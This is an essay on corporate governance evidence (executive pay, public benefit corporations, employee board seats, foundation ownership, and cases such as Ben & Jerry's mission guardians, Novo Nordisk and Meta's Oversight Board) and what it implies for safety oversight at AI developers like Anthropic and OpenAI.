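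*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* looks at companies that let options vest ahead of schedule, and likewise finds that chief executives with shorter horizons spend less on long-term investment. Neither result proves that the cuts were bad, since an executive worried about the share price might finally have cancelled a wasteful project. In a later paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) explains that later share returns can't show whether investment cuts were harmful, because so many other decisions affect those returns. The paper therefore studies share buybacks and acquisitions, which are easier to follow. Both were more common when more stock was vesting, and weaker returns followed over the next few years.

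Safety research at an AI company is an obvious target for such a cut, because it costs money now and its main benefit is preventing later accidents. Vesting dates could also influence launch dates. If the chief executive's stock vests three weeks after a planned release, a two-month delay would move the good news past the date on which she can sell. A board could easily guard against this by comparing the vesting and release calendars before it considers a launch, and by asking anyone whose shares vest between the planned date and a possible later one to leave the decision to others.

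### Bonuses for social goals

Some companies pay executives for meeting goals other than profit, such as lower emissions or fewer accidents. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that the share of S&P 500 companies doing this rose from 12 percent in 2004 to 37 percent in 2013. The practice was more common in industries with high emissions, such as mining and oil. After companies adopted it, they rose in value, focused more on the long term, and undertook more social and environmental initiatives.

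This is the best evidence for safety bonuses. But no close vote or outside ruling decided which companies adopted them, so a board that already intended to clean up its factories might have added a bonus as part of that effort.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made the leading case against such pay in a 2022 study of the largest American companies. Their first objection, which resembles Holmström and Milgrom's point about teachers, is that a bonus can reward only a few narrow goals, so executives may neglect the rest. Their second is that companies disclose so little about the goals that outsiders can't tell whether an executive was paid for meeting a demanding target or an easy one. The directors who set the target may also be friendly with the executive who must meet it.

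Flammer and colleagues' findings partly answer the first objection, because companies did more for society after they adopted such pay, rather than merely reporting that they had. The findings don't answer the second, because the average could rise even if many bonuses rewarded no real improvement. A company could meet that objection by publishing the target in advance and letting an outsider judge the result.

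Microsoft, a large AI developer, shows how small these incentives can be compared with the rest of an executive's pay. After Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through its systems, the company announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received about $5 million, roughly half of what the formula would have given him. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to $79 million, because most of it was stock.

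Security at Microsoft mainly means keeping intruders out, which customers will pay for, but keeping a model from helping intruders elsewhere is harder to sell. No leading AI developer appears to have published a pay formula that depends on how safe its models are for the public.

### How AI developers pay now

AI developers pay their senior people mostly in stock. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned nearly $18 million in 2025, largely in stock and options, and Daniela Amodei, its president, earned $16.4 million, according to The Straits Times. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so its value rises with the share price but can't fall below zero if the price collapses. Options encourage risk-taking more than any other common form of pay.

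Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading on Nasdaq. The listing made thousands of employees millionaires on paper. An engineer with $4 million in shares at the offer price gained about $700,000 that day, more than three times the $200,000 that the reviewer would lose from a two-month delay. Employees whose wealth can change this much in a day may care less about a single delay than the superstakeholder argument implies.

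Many employees also have stock that hasn't vested. Anthropic's value on its first day was as much as $1.5 trillion counting existing shares, and about $2 trillion when analysts added the options and unvested shares it had promised to staff. Unvested stock can give employees reasons both to report a danger and to stay quiet. An engineer who can't sell until 2029 loses money if a disaster in 2028 ruins the company, so she has a reason to prevent one. But she usually forfeits unvested stock if the company dismisses her. If $1.5 million of the reviewer's $4 million had yet to vest, dismissal could cost her more than ten times the $140,000 that Dey and colleagues' average whistleblower could expect. She might recover it by suing under SB 53, but the case could take years. A company that wanted employees to report dangers could promise in their contracts that anyone it dismisses after a well-founded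 safety report keeps their unvested shares.

The seven co-founders are a special case because their stakes are so large that a safety bonus could hardly influence them. Together they own about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or about $21 billion each on average. Even if Anthropic made an entire $18 million pay package depend on safety, a founder with an average stake would lose more from a 0.1 percent fall in the share price than from forfeiting the package.

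The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity does more to weaken their interest in the share price. If a delayed model cut that price by 5 percent, the founders' combined stake would lose $7.5 billion in value, but $6 billion of that would have gone to charity. Each founder would lose about $214 million of the money they had planned to keep, a large sum but probably not enough to change how they live.

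The pledge does much less to weaken the motive to launch for a founder who cares about her causes. If she expects her gift to save lives, a higher share price means more lives saved, and she can sincerely tell herself that a delay costs the poor $6 billion. Employees who plan to give their shares away could reason the same way. The pledge therefore protects best against greed, and it may give a sincere philanthropist a respectable reason to launch.

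Founder LLC, the company through which the founders vote, has a rule that more clearly encourages long-term thinking. The other founders can remove a founder who has sold too many shares. A founder who wants to keep her vote must therefore keep a stake in Anthropic, whose value could fall after a careless release. Like most long-term pay, the rule gives her a financial reason to care only about harm that eventually reaches the company, so she would lose no money from an attack on a hospital that nobody traced back to the model.

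## Data on companies whose boards answer to more than shareholders

With whistleblower rewards and long-term pay, directors still work mainly for shareholders. Lawmakers and founders have also tried to change whom directors work for. More than thirty US states let directors consider employees and communities, and Delaware requires directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) to do so. Germany and the Nordic countries have given employees seats on boards, and some Danish founders have transferred their whole company to a foundation. Economists and lawyers have studied all four changes, listed here from mildest to most drastic.

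### Permission to consider other people

Constituency statutes are state laws that let directors weigh the interests of groups such as employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. States passed most of them between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, when hostile takeovers were common and labor unions worried about layoffs, but Delaware never adopted one.

Many US states have passed laws that let directors consider the interests of groups other than shareholders, such as employees and customers. Because the states acted in different years, Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) could compare companies whose state had just passed such a law with companies elsewhere over the same period. The companies covered by the laws then obtained more patents, and later inventors cited each patent more often. Using a similar method, Lu and Wei (2024) found that the laws raised sales growth by 1.7 percent,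 and by more at companies that rely heavily on labor or make durable goods.

Permission therefore seems to have had some effect. But shareholders also want patents and sales, so these results don't show whether directors ever put another group ahead of them. The sale of a company is a better test, because a buyer who promises not to lay people off will pay less, so any protection for employees reduces what shareholders receive.

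Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, read the documents for 110 sales of listed companies to private equity firms (investors that buy whole companies, usually to resell them) between 2000 and 2019. Each company was covered by a state constituency statute. The directors knew how to bargain. Half of the negotiations lasted more than 172 days, and the buyer improved its offer in 78 percent of the sales.

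| Who gained | What the directors obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median price 25 percent above the market's |
| Executives | A median of $8 million for the team, besides the gains on their own shares |
| Employees | Limits on firing in 3 percent of deals; pay and benefits maintained, usually for about a year, in 68 percent |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8 percent; continued local investment or charity in 4 percent |
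| Customers | One promise to respect a privacy policy |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

Even these figures make the deals look better than they were. In 94 percent of them, the contract said that third parties such as employees could not enforce it. Bebchuk and colleagues followed up ten of the acquisitions and found that six were followed by layoffs, a relocated headquarters or both.

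The directors might have feared that shareholders would vote down a lower price. Bebchuk and colleagues tested this on 30 deals in which the buyer paid a premium of more than 25 percent over the market price and holders of over 70 percent of all shares voted yes. If one of these companies had been worth $1 billion, its directors could have given up a tenth of a 25 percent premium, or $25 million, and shareholders would still have gained 22.5 percent. The $25 million would have paid 500 laid-off workers $50,000 each. Only two of the 30 deals protected anyone. One buyer agreed to keep the headquarters for a year if that was commercially reasonable, and the other agreed to keep 25 particular employees.

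Directors who cared about employees might also have refused to sell, and a study of completed sales would miss them. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that such directors would usually do better to sell with protections attached, so some deals with serious protections ought to exist. That is persuasive unless the directors thought no promise would bind the buyer after they had left. A few boards may well have turned buyers away for that reason, but this probably doesn't explain nearly all the protections missing from the table. Bebchuk and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, which is that directors and executives own shares and so gain from a higher price, but gain nothing from a promise to the workforce.

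Their findings and the patent results can both be right. In an ordinary year, a company needs its engineers to stay and its customers to return, so treating them well is profitable, and a law that makes directors comfortable doing so could lead to more inventions. A board that is selling the company will not need those people next year. A less flattering reading of the patents is that the statutes gave managers another reason to refuse a takeover, and managers who felt safer may have spent more on research without caring any more about employees. On either reading, directors used their permission where it suited the company. In the invented Monday release, the patients whose hospitals would be attacked have nothing to offer the company in return for a two-month delay.

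### When Nevada also weakened the shareholders' protection

Nevada has had a constituency statute since 1991, but its courts kept following Delaware's view that shareholders come first. In 2017 the legislature passed a law to stop this. The law also gave directors and officers more protection from shareholder lawsuits. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, compared Nevada companies with others in the two years before and after the law.

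The Nevada companies' value relative to their assets fell by more than 4 percent. Directors missed more meetings, boards became less independent, and chief executives' pay rose further above that of their peers. The companies bought more businesses, especially ones unrelated to their own, and investors reacted less favorably to those purchases. The companies' social and environmental performance also got worse.

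This is weaker evidence against freeing directors from shareholders than it seems, because the law both let directors consider everyone's interests and made them very hard to sue. Barzuza (2026), in *Nevada v. Delaware*, explains that a Nevada shareholder has to allege intentional wrongdoing before a judge will let her case go ahead, and that the state denies her the company records that could show it. Directors with that much freedom and so little risk of being sued may simply look after themselves, so the experiment can't show what the wider purpose would have done alone. In *The Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy*, Bennett and colleagues draw only the limited lesson that anyone who broadens a company's purpose should strengthen accountability at the same time.

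Of the two leading AI developers, only OpenAI has paired its wider purpose with a public enforcer, through its agreements with California and Delaware.

### The duty of a public benefit corporation

Nevada changed the rules for companies that already existed, whereas a company becomes a PBC only if its founders or shareholders choose that form. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found that venture capital firms were coming to accept PBCs as investments, although the legal form itself may have mattered little to them. They expected investment to remain confined to small, young companies for some time, but by June 2026 investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs, at more than $1.8 trillion together.

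The fullest data come from *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), which identified every public benefit corporation (PBC) registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024. There were more than 6,000, about 1 percent of the corporations formed there since 2013. Within three years of their founding, 11.2 percent of the PBCs had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6 percent of other Delaware start-ups. The gap shrinks to 2.9 percentage points when Chen and Mezzanotti compare companies founded in the same year and leave out those that became PBCs later.

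So the duty doesn't deter investors. They might like companies with a mission, or expect the mission to cost them nothing. Chen and Mezzanotti have good evidence that a preference for such companies plays a part. A venture capital firm became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after it raised a fund that mentioned social goals. When states told their public pension funds to ignore such goals, the share of local venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.2 percent. An AI developer that relies on investors' goodwill towards its mission could therefore lose some of that goodwill for political reasons unrelated to its models.

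There is also evidence for the less flattering explanation. Investments in public benefit corporations (PBCs) were at least as likely as others to end in a stock market listing, so investors who backed a mission did not obviously give up money. Chen and Mezzanotti caution that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary corporation, and their data can't show whether any board turned down revenue to serve the company's stated benefit.

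Delaware public benefit corporations may keep their reports to stockholders private, so outsiders can't easily tell how many companies write them or how many of the reports are candid. The law firm Pomerantz notes in *Shareholder Interests Appear to Remain Front and Center in Public Benefit Corporations* that some other states require public reports. Delaware's registration data also don't record which benefit each company promised to pursue.

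In the thirteen years since Delaware created the public benefit corporation, no court appears to have held directors of one liable for wrongly balancing shareholders' interests against others'. Boards may have behaved well, but the law makes such suits so hard to win that careless boards would probably have escaped liability too.

Shareholders can also remove the duty by voting to give up PBC status. At first, owners of 90 percent of the shares had to approve a change into or out of the PBC form. Delaware lowered this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Fisch and Solomon ask what the statute is worth to a listed company if its shareholders can abandon the form so easily. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) likewise argues that the statute's default rules undermine the form as a commitment.

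A company can write stricter rules than the defaults, as OpenAI did by giving its Foundation a veto over changes to the mission. At Anthropic, the founders' special share alone carries enough votes for a simple majority, but the board would have to propose a change first, and the Trust elects most of the board.

The essay *A Strong First Step* (2026) defends PBCs by arguing that boards that take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. That is probably true, but it describes directors who were already inclined to put the public first.

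### Employees on the board

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect some of a company's directors, so it changes who votes as well as what directors may consider. Critics have long predicted that it would discourage investment by creating what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose investors could put $100 million into a factory that will earn them $120 million. Once the factory is built, they can't take the money back out, and directors elected by the workforce could push for $30 million in higher wages, leaving the investors with less than they put in. Investors who foresee this won't build the factory.

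A German reform created an unusually good test of employee representation on boards. Germany had required stock corporations to give employees a third of their board seats. The reform abolished this requirement for companies incorporated after August 1994 and made it permanent for slightly older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies founded just before the reform with companies founded just after. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, in case companies founded earlier differed for some other reason.

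Jäger and colleagues found no hold-up. Companies with employee directors had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger than companies without them. More surprisingly, employees did not get higher wages. Their share of the income the company produced did not change, and neither did how much their wages rose when the company did well. Owners therefore didn't lose profit to wages. But they had to pay for the larger capital stock, so these results don't show whether they earned as good a return on their money.

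One possible reason for the extra investment is that employees receive wages instead of dividends, and new equipment makes their jobs safer. The wage result probably arises because directors with a third of the votes lose whenever the other directors vote together.

The Nordic evidence is similar. A 2020 study of Norwegian companies by Blandhol and colleagues also found that employee directors had little or no effect on wages, according to VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare, and firm performance*. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils in companies with at least 150 staff, to help employees and managers talk to each other. Productivity rose. Employees were no less likely to quit, but companies dismissed fewer of them during the recession at the time. Harju and colleagues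 think the productivity gain came from shared information.

That is the most useful result here for an AI developer. Under California's SB 53, the reviewer's anonymous report might take nearly three months to reach the directors. If employees elected a director, the reviewer could tell that director on Friday afternoon, and the other directors would hear about it before the launch, even if they then outvoted the employee director. Employees would need less than a third of the seats for this.

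Employees would be poor guardians of the public in other respects. Many of them own shares, so a director they elected who persuaded the board to delay a profitable model would cost them money and might lose the next election. The German results also suggest that employees gain little from holding a minority of seats, even on wages, where they have every reason to try. If only safety staff elected the director, he would be better informed, but they usually own shares too.

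### Companies that belong to a foundation

In Denmark and some neighboring countries, a founder can give a company to an enterprise foundation (Thomsen and Kavadis 2022), a self-governing body with no owners. One such foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Investors can't buy control from such a foundation, and it can wait a long time for results.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, uses Danish data to compare companies owned by industrial foundations with other companies. The foundations rarely gave up their companies, and those companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than the others. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that foundation-owned companies live five times longer than other types of companies.

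Low debt probably explains part of this. If a company's assets fall in value from $100 million to $75 million, it becomes insolvent if it owes $80 million but still has $55 million in equity if it owes $20 million. But low debt also tends to reduce owners' returns in good years, and a company that lasts a century may have earned less in each decade than one that investors sold after twenty years. The Danish evidence is stronger on survival than on profit.

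It also has a serious selection problem, because founders decide which companies a foundation gets, and they seldom give away a failing business. A company donated after forty years had already survived that long, while the comparison group includes start-ups that failed in their second year. The donated company would look long-lived even if the foundation did nothing for it. A fairer test would measure survival from the day of the donation and compare the company with others that were then equally old, large and profitable. Even then, the foundation might not be the cause of any difference, because a founder who chooses one may also have been unusually cautious about debt, and the company may have kept that habit.

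In a 2019 corrigendum, Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that their project, which studied industrial foundations, had received grants from nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on a figure as striking as five times.

The lower manager turnover is also ambiguous. A foundation may be giving a good chief executive time, or it may be too comfortable to dismiss a bad one, and the turnover figures look the same either way. A mission guardian at an AI developer needs to be patient enough to accept a bad quarter and ready to act against a manager within days. The Danish data support the idea that foundations are patient, but not that they can act that quickly.

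A Danish foundation-owned company that borrows little can also risk disappointing investors more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, which rely on outsiders to pay for computing power. A two-month delay would be much easier for a developer that could pay for its next model out of its own savings.

### When the people at risk are strangers

Most of the people who gained in these studies already had some influence over the company. Engineers can resign, customers can shop elsewhere, and German employees had votes. The people a private equity buyer was likely to hurt had very little influence over the directors selling the company, and they got almost nothing. If attackers used an AI model to shut down a hospital, the people in it would have even less influence over the model's developer, because they may never have heard of it.

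Employees are easy to identify and can elect directors, but nobody can list the people a model will harm in the future, so someone else would have to choose a representative for them, as Anthropic's trustees choose directors. It would then matter a great deal whom that representative felt obliged to please.

A right to enforce is more practical. The private equity contracts lacked one, because buyers promised to keep a headquarters in a city but added a clause that prevented the city from holding them to it. An AI developer could promise in a contract to delay any model that gives novices much better help in attacking hospitals, and name a public body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, that could go to court if the developer broke the promise. The agency would not need to own shares or rely on the developer's continued goodwill.

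The promise would have to be specific, since a judge could do little to enforce a pledge to act responsibly. The agency would also need the test results before the launch, or it would learn of a breach only after hospitals reported the harm. A company could reasonably object that agencies make mistakes and that a wrong decision might cost it $300 million a month. The contract could address this by limiting any delay to a fixed period, such as sixty days, unless a court extended it.

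## Case records of mission guardians and public directors outside AI

When Unilever, the British consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it made an enforceable promise of this kind to preserve the ice cream maker's social mission. It relied on a board of directors, not a public agency, to hold it to that promise. The directors and their successors kept their seats for 25 years, until a new owner removed them in about six weeks.

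### What the Ben & Jerry's directors controlled

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign for causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and Unilever made an offer. To close the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs the arrangement from the legal documents. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and only they could remove one another.

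These nine mission guardians had primary responsibility for the social mission and a narrow veto. They could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the brand in ways that a majority reasonably judged to be against its "essential integrity". Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff.

The guardians seem to have won at least one costly conflict. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors thought this would devastate the local economy and objected that it would betray the mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. This is the directors' own account, from a later lawsuit. They had other quarrels over the two decades and sometimes considered suing, but none became a public fight.

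### Sales in Israeli-controlled territory

The Israeli businessman Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. From about 2014, activists pressed the directors to end those sales. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

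The chief executive added a sentence saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors did not want it, but they did not control the company's website, so they sent their own statement to NBC News. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the settlements would have meant leaving Israel altogether.

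Politicians from both American parties criticized the decision, at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the whole business in Israel and the territories, including the brand's Hebrew name. The directors could veto licences, but Zinger no longer needed a licence because he owned the business.

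The directors sued, and in December 2022 they settled too. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. When Mittal picked two groups that support boycotts of Israel, Unilever refused to consent, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again over the payments and over what they called censorship of their statements on Gaza, which Unilever denied.

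In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum promptly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining guardians resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

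A federal judge in New York dismissed most of the directors' case in August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He read the 2000 agreement as giving them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who appoints and removes directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments. Five days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice. Cohen called this improper in an interview with Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*.

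The separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year from the company, will suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Mittal is suing for defamation, and Magnum accuses her of abusive conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

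The brand still takes political stands. When Cohen complained in September that it had gone quiet, a spokesperson listed its recent stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights and a campaign called "Fudge Fascism", according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*. But someone else now decides which stands are too expensive.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares all want revenue and a guardian gains nothing by resisting them. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they also worry that a guardian could do too much, losing investors a lot of money and still setting the mission back. Nobody can replace a guardian who uses her power badly, or design a bonus for pursuing a goal as open-ended as the good of society.

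Fried and Reiter call this double trouble. They find it at both companies where investors could not remove the guardians: Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, whose board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Their only other example is Anthropic, whose fail-safe they think makes such a disaster much less likely. They predict that few companies will choose fully protected guardians again.

Two failures out of two is striking, but the sample is very small. Fried and Reiter count only companies that have outside investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit from the start. That leaves out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no such investors, and Hershey, whose controlling trust needs the company's profits to run a school. These exclusions are reasonable, but with so few cases, one more could change the conclusion. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected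 to one of the disputes. He is therefore not a complete outsider, though this doesn't make the account wrong.

The boycott decision surely cost Unilever something, but the harm to its investors is hard to measure, and nobody has separated it from the effects of other events. Fried described guardians who could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, in an interview for Gioino's (2026) *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, while Fried and Reiter's paper gives almost $10 billion over a very short period. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the boycott announcement, and one of the press reports that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Another linked the chief executive's later departure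 to a failed takeover of part of the drug maker GSK. The states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings, less than 1 percent of a company worth about $150 billion.

If the guardians had done nothing, Zinger would probably have renewed his licence and gone on selling in the same places. Their decision led to him becoming an owner instead of a licensee, which is worse for them because they can never again refuse to renew his licence. In return they obtained promises worth at least $25 million for causes they supported, though Unilever allegedly didn't keep some of those promises. The more serious loss came later, when they lost their seats because of the fight and with them any say over future cases like Waterbury.

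It is also unclear that the directors failed because they had too much power. Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights, and directors with a veto over that transfer could have stopped it. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. An AI company could get around its guardian in the same way if the guardian could stop it from releasing a model but not from transferring the model to a partner that would release it.

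The argument is strongest on the mission's boundaries. The 2000 documents list eleven priorities, such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and describe the mission as progressive but nonpartisan. Fried and Reiter think a boycott over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside that mission, but the directors disagreed, and no one had the authority to settle the question quickly. "Safety" at an AI developer is no easier to define. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could sincerely disagree about whether it covers a model's political bias.

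Harm to investors is half of double trouble, but a guardian exists partly to impose such costs. In the hypothetical Monday release, a committee that ordered the two-month delay would cost investors $600 million and would be doing its job. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians who hurt investors but advance the mission might be working as intended. A guardian who never costs investors money may have excellent judgment or may have stopped protecting the mission, and for most of Ben & Jerry's twenty quiet years, outsiders can't tell which.

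### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

Danish data on foundation ownership show that foundations are patient owners, but not whether they can act quickly against managers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds most of the votes at Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has since done so.

Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive in 2025. The board then proposed adding a few new members while keeping some continuity, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*. They could not agree, and on 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, announced that he would leave. Seven of the twelve directors left 24 days later. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, also became chair of the company's board (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Between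 spring 2025 and November 2026, eight members of the executive team left or said they would, according to *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026).

This could be called long-term stewardship because the foundation isn't going to sell, so it can accept a year of upheaval for the sake of the next twenty. Sørensen plans to stay only two or three years, and he told investors that the foundation does not want to be this involved for long, BioSpace reported.

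Commercial urgency explains the timing better. Rivals such as Eli Lilly were taking customers, and the shares fell by 49 percent in the year to February 2026, according to Jacobsen and Rasmussen's *Novo Nordisk nomme deux vétérans de l'industrie pharmaceutique*. Sørensen complained that the old board had reacted too slowly to trouble in the American market, not that it had neglected patients or research.

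The foundation's purposes include giving the company a stable basis and funding medical research, for which it needs dividends. Fried and Reiter therefore treat its interests as close to those of other investors. The two motives favored the same action in 2025, so the episode is evidence of what a guardian with most of the votes can do in under a month, but it doesn't show whether this one would ever use that power to give up revenue.

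Independence did not protect the directors who disagreed with the foundation. The five who stayed were the head of the foundation's investment company and four directors elected by employees. Under Danish law the foundation does not choose the employee directors, so it could not remove them with the others.

### Directors appointed by the president

The United States has sometimes tried to represent the public more directly by letting the president appoint some of a private company's directors. When Congress subsidized the Union Pacific railroad in the 1860s, the president appointed five of the company's twenty directors. The law barred these five from owning the company's shares, put at least one of them on every standing committee, and required them to answer the interior secretary's questions. But the other fifteen directors could outvote them, and insiders still overcharged the railroad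 through a construction company, Crédit Mobilier. One government director, the congressman James Brooks, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares through his son-in-law, and the House of Representatives censured him in 1873.

A century later Congress gave public directors less support and direction. It set up Comsat in 1962 as a private company to run international satellite communications. The president named three of its fifteen directors, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and other shareholders elected six. The president's three directors saw the same board papers as their colleagues, but they had no staff, and the statute gave them no separate duty and did not provide for instructions from the president. The government could influence Comsat more effectively through a federal commission that regulated its charges and through officials who could instruct it on its dealings with foreign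 partners. The seats lasted until about 2000, when Congress lifted the limits on Comsat's ownership and the defence company Lockheed Martin bought it.

Congress turned Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, over to private shareholders in 1968. Afterward, the U.S. president appointed five of its directors, who served for a year at a time. At least three had to come from home building, mortgage lending and real estate. Those industries gained when Fannie Mae bought more loans, so public directors from them had little reason to ask whether it was buying too many.

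The Bush administration stopped filling these seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008, weeks before the government took control of the failing company. By then few people defended the seats, which encouraged investors to think that the government stood behind Fannie Mae's debts but gave the government too few votes to control the risks.

### Putting members of the public on AI boards

After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for members of the public to sit on the boards of AI companies. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* quotes him as saying that they would have "visibility on what is going on" and could act differently from regulators. The institute, which sells training to directors, doubts that every board would like the idea and expects outsiders to seem a nuisance before they bring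 tangible benefits.

The American record suggests that a board seat alone won't make a public director the nuisance the public may need. A public director at a Delaware company would owe her duties to the company and its stockholders, like everyone else on the board, and would normally have to keep its secrets. In the Monday case, she might learn of the reviewer's finding, lose the vote and be unable to warn a hospital. Union Pacific's law partly addressed this problem by providing a line to the interior secretary. An AI company's charter could similarly let public directors report a safety concern to a named agency without the board's consent.

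### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a body outside the company that reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's platforms. Meta launched it in 2019 and funded it through a trust, starting with $130 million. Meta must comply when the board rules that a post should stay up or come down. The board also makes broader recommendations, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly.

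Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in that figure, which gives clearer policy wording the same weight as a change that would lose Meta users. A single post is worth almost nothing to Meta, so its compliance with decisions about posts is little evidence of how it would act with much more at stake.

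In the most prominent case, in 2021, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that an indefinite penalty had no basis in the company's rules. It gave Meta six months to choose a penalty that did, and Meta chose a two-year suspension. The Board's published reasons thus led Meta to apply its own rules to a very powerful user, though Meta still set the penalty.

The Oversight Board has no power over Meta's business decisions, so it cannot order the company to redesign a product or delay a launch. When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, the board could criticize the change but not stop it. An equivalent body at an AI developer might rule on whether a chatbot should have refused a particular request but be unable to delay a release.

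Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to create bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. They recommend giving these bodies funding that the company can't take back, and giving their members fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. They contrast these terms with the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees.

### What went with influence

| | Sources of information | Money | Could the company or its owner remove them? | Published reasons | Largest known conflict |
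|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's guardians | Managers whom Unilever controlled | Depended on the owner | Not under the 2000 terms, but Magnum did | Sometimes, through the press | Lost on Israel |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Its own people on the board | Its own wealth | No | A short public explanation | Won, but in favor of growth |
| President's directors | Board papers | No separate budget | No, but their terms were short | No duty to publish | No known win |
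| Meta's Oversight Board | Case files, largely from Meta | A trust | Not for its rulings | In every case | Binding on posts only |

Votes mattered most in these cases. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace directors without anyone's agreement, whereas the president's directors always needed allies. The Ben & Jerry's guardians held most of the board seats, but Magnum owned the shares and eventually rewrote the rules for those seats. At OpenAI, the Foundation must approve changes to the company's governance guidelines, which would make a similar move harder.

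Ben & Jerry's guardians had about the strongest protection against removal on paper, but it lasted only until an owner was willing to test it in court. Term limits are sensible in themselves, because a fixed term known in advance lets guardians change without letting the owner choose when. Magnum's limit was so effective at removing guardians because it counted the years they had already served.

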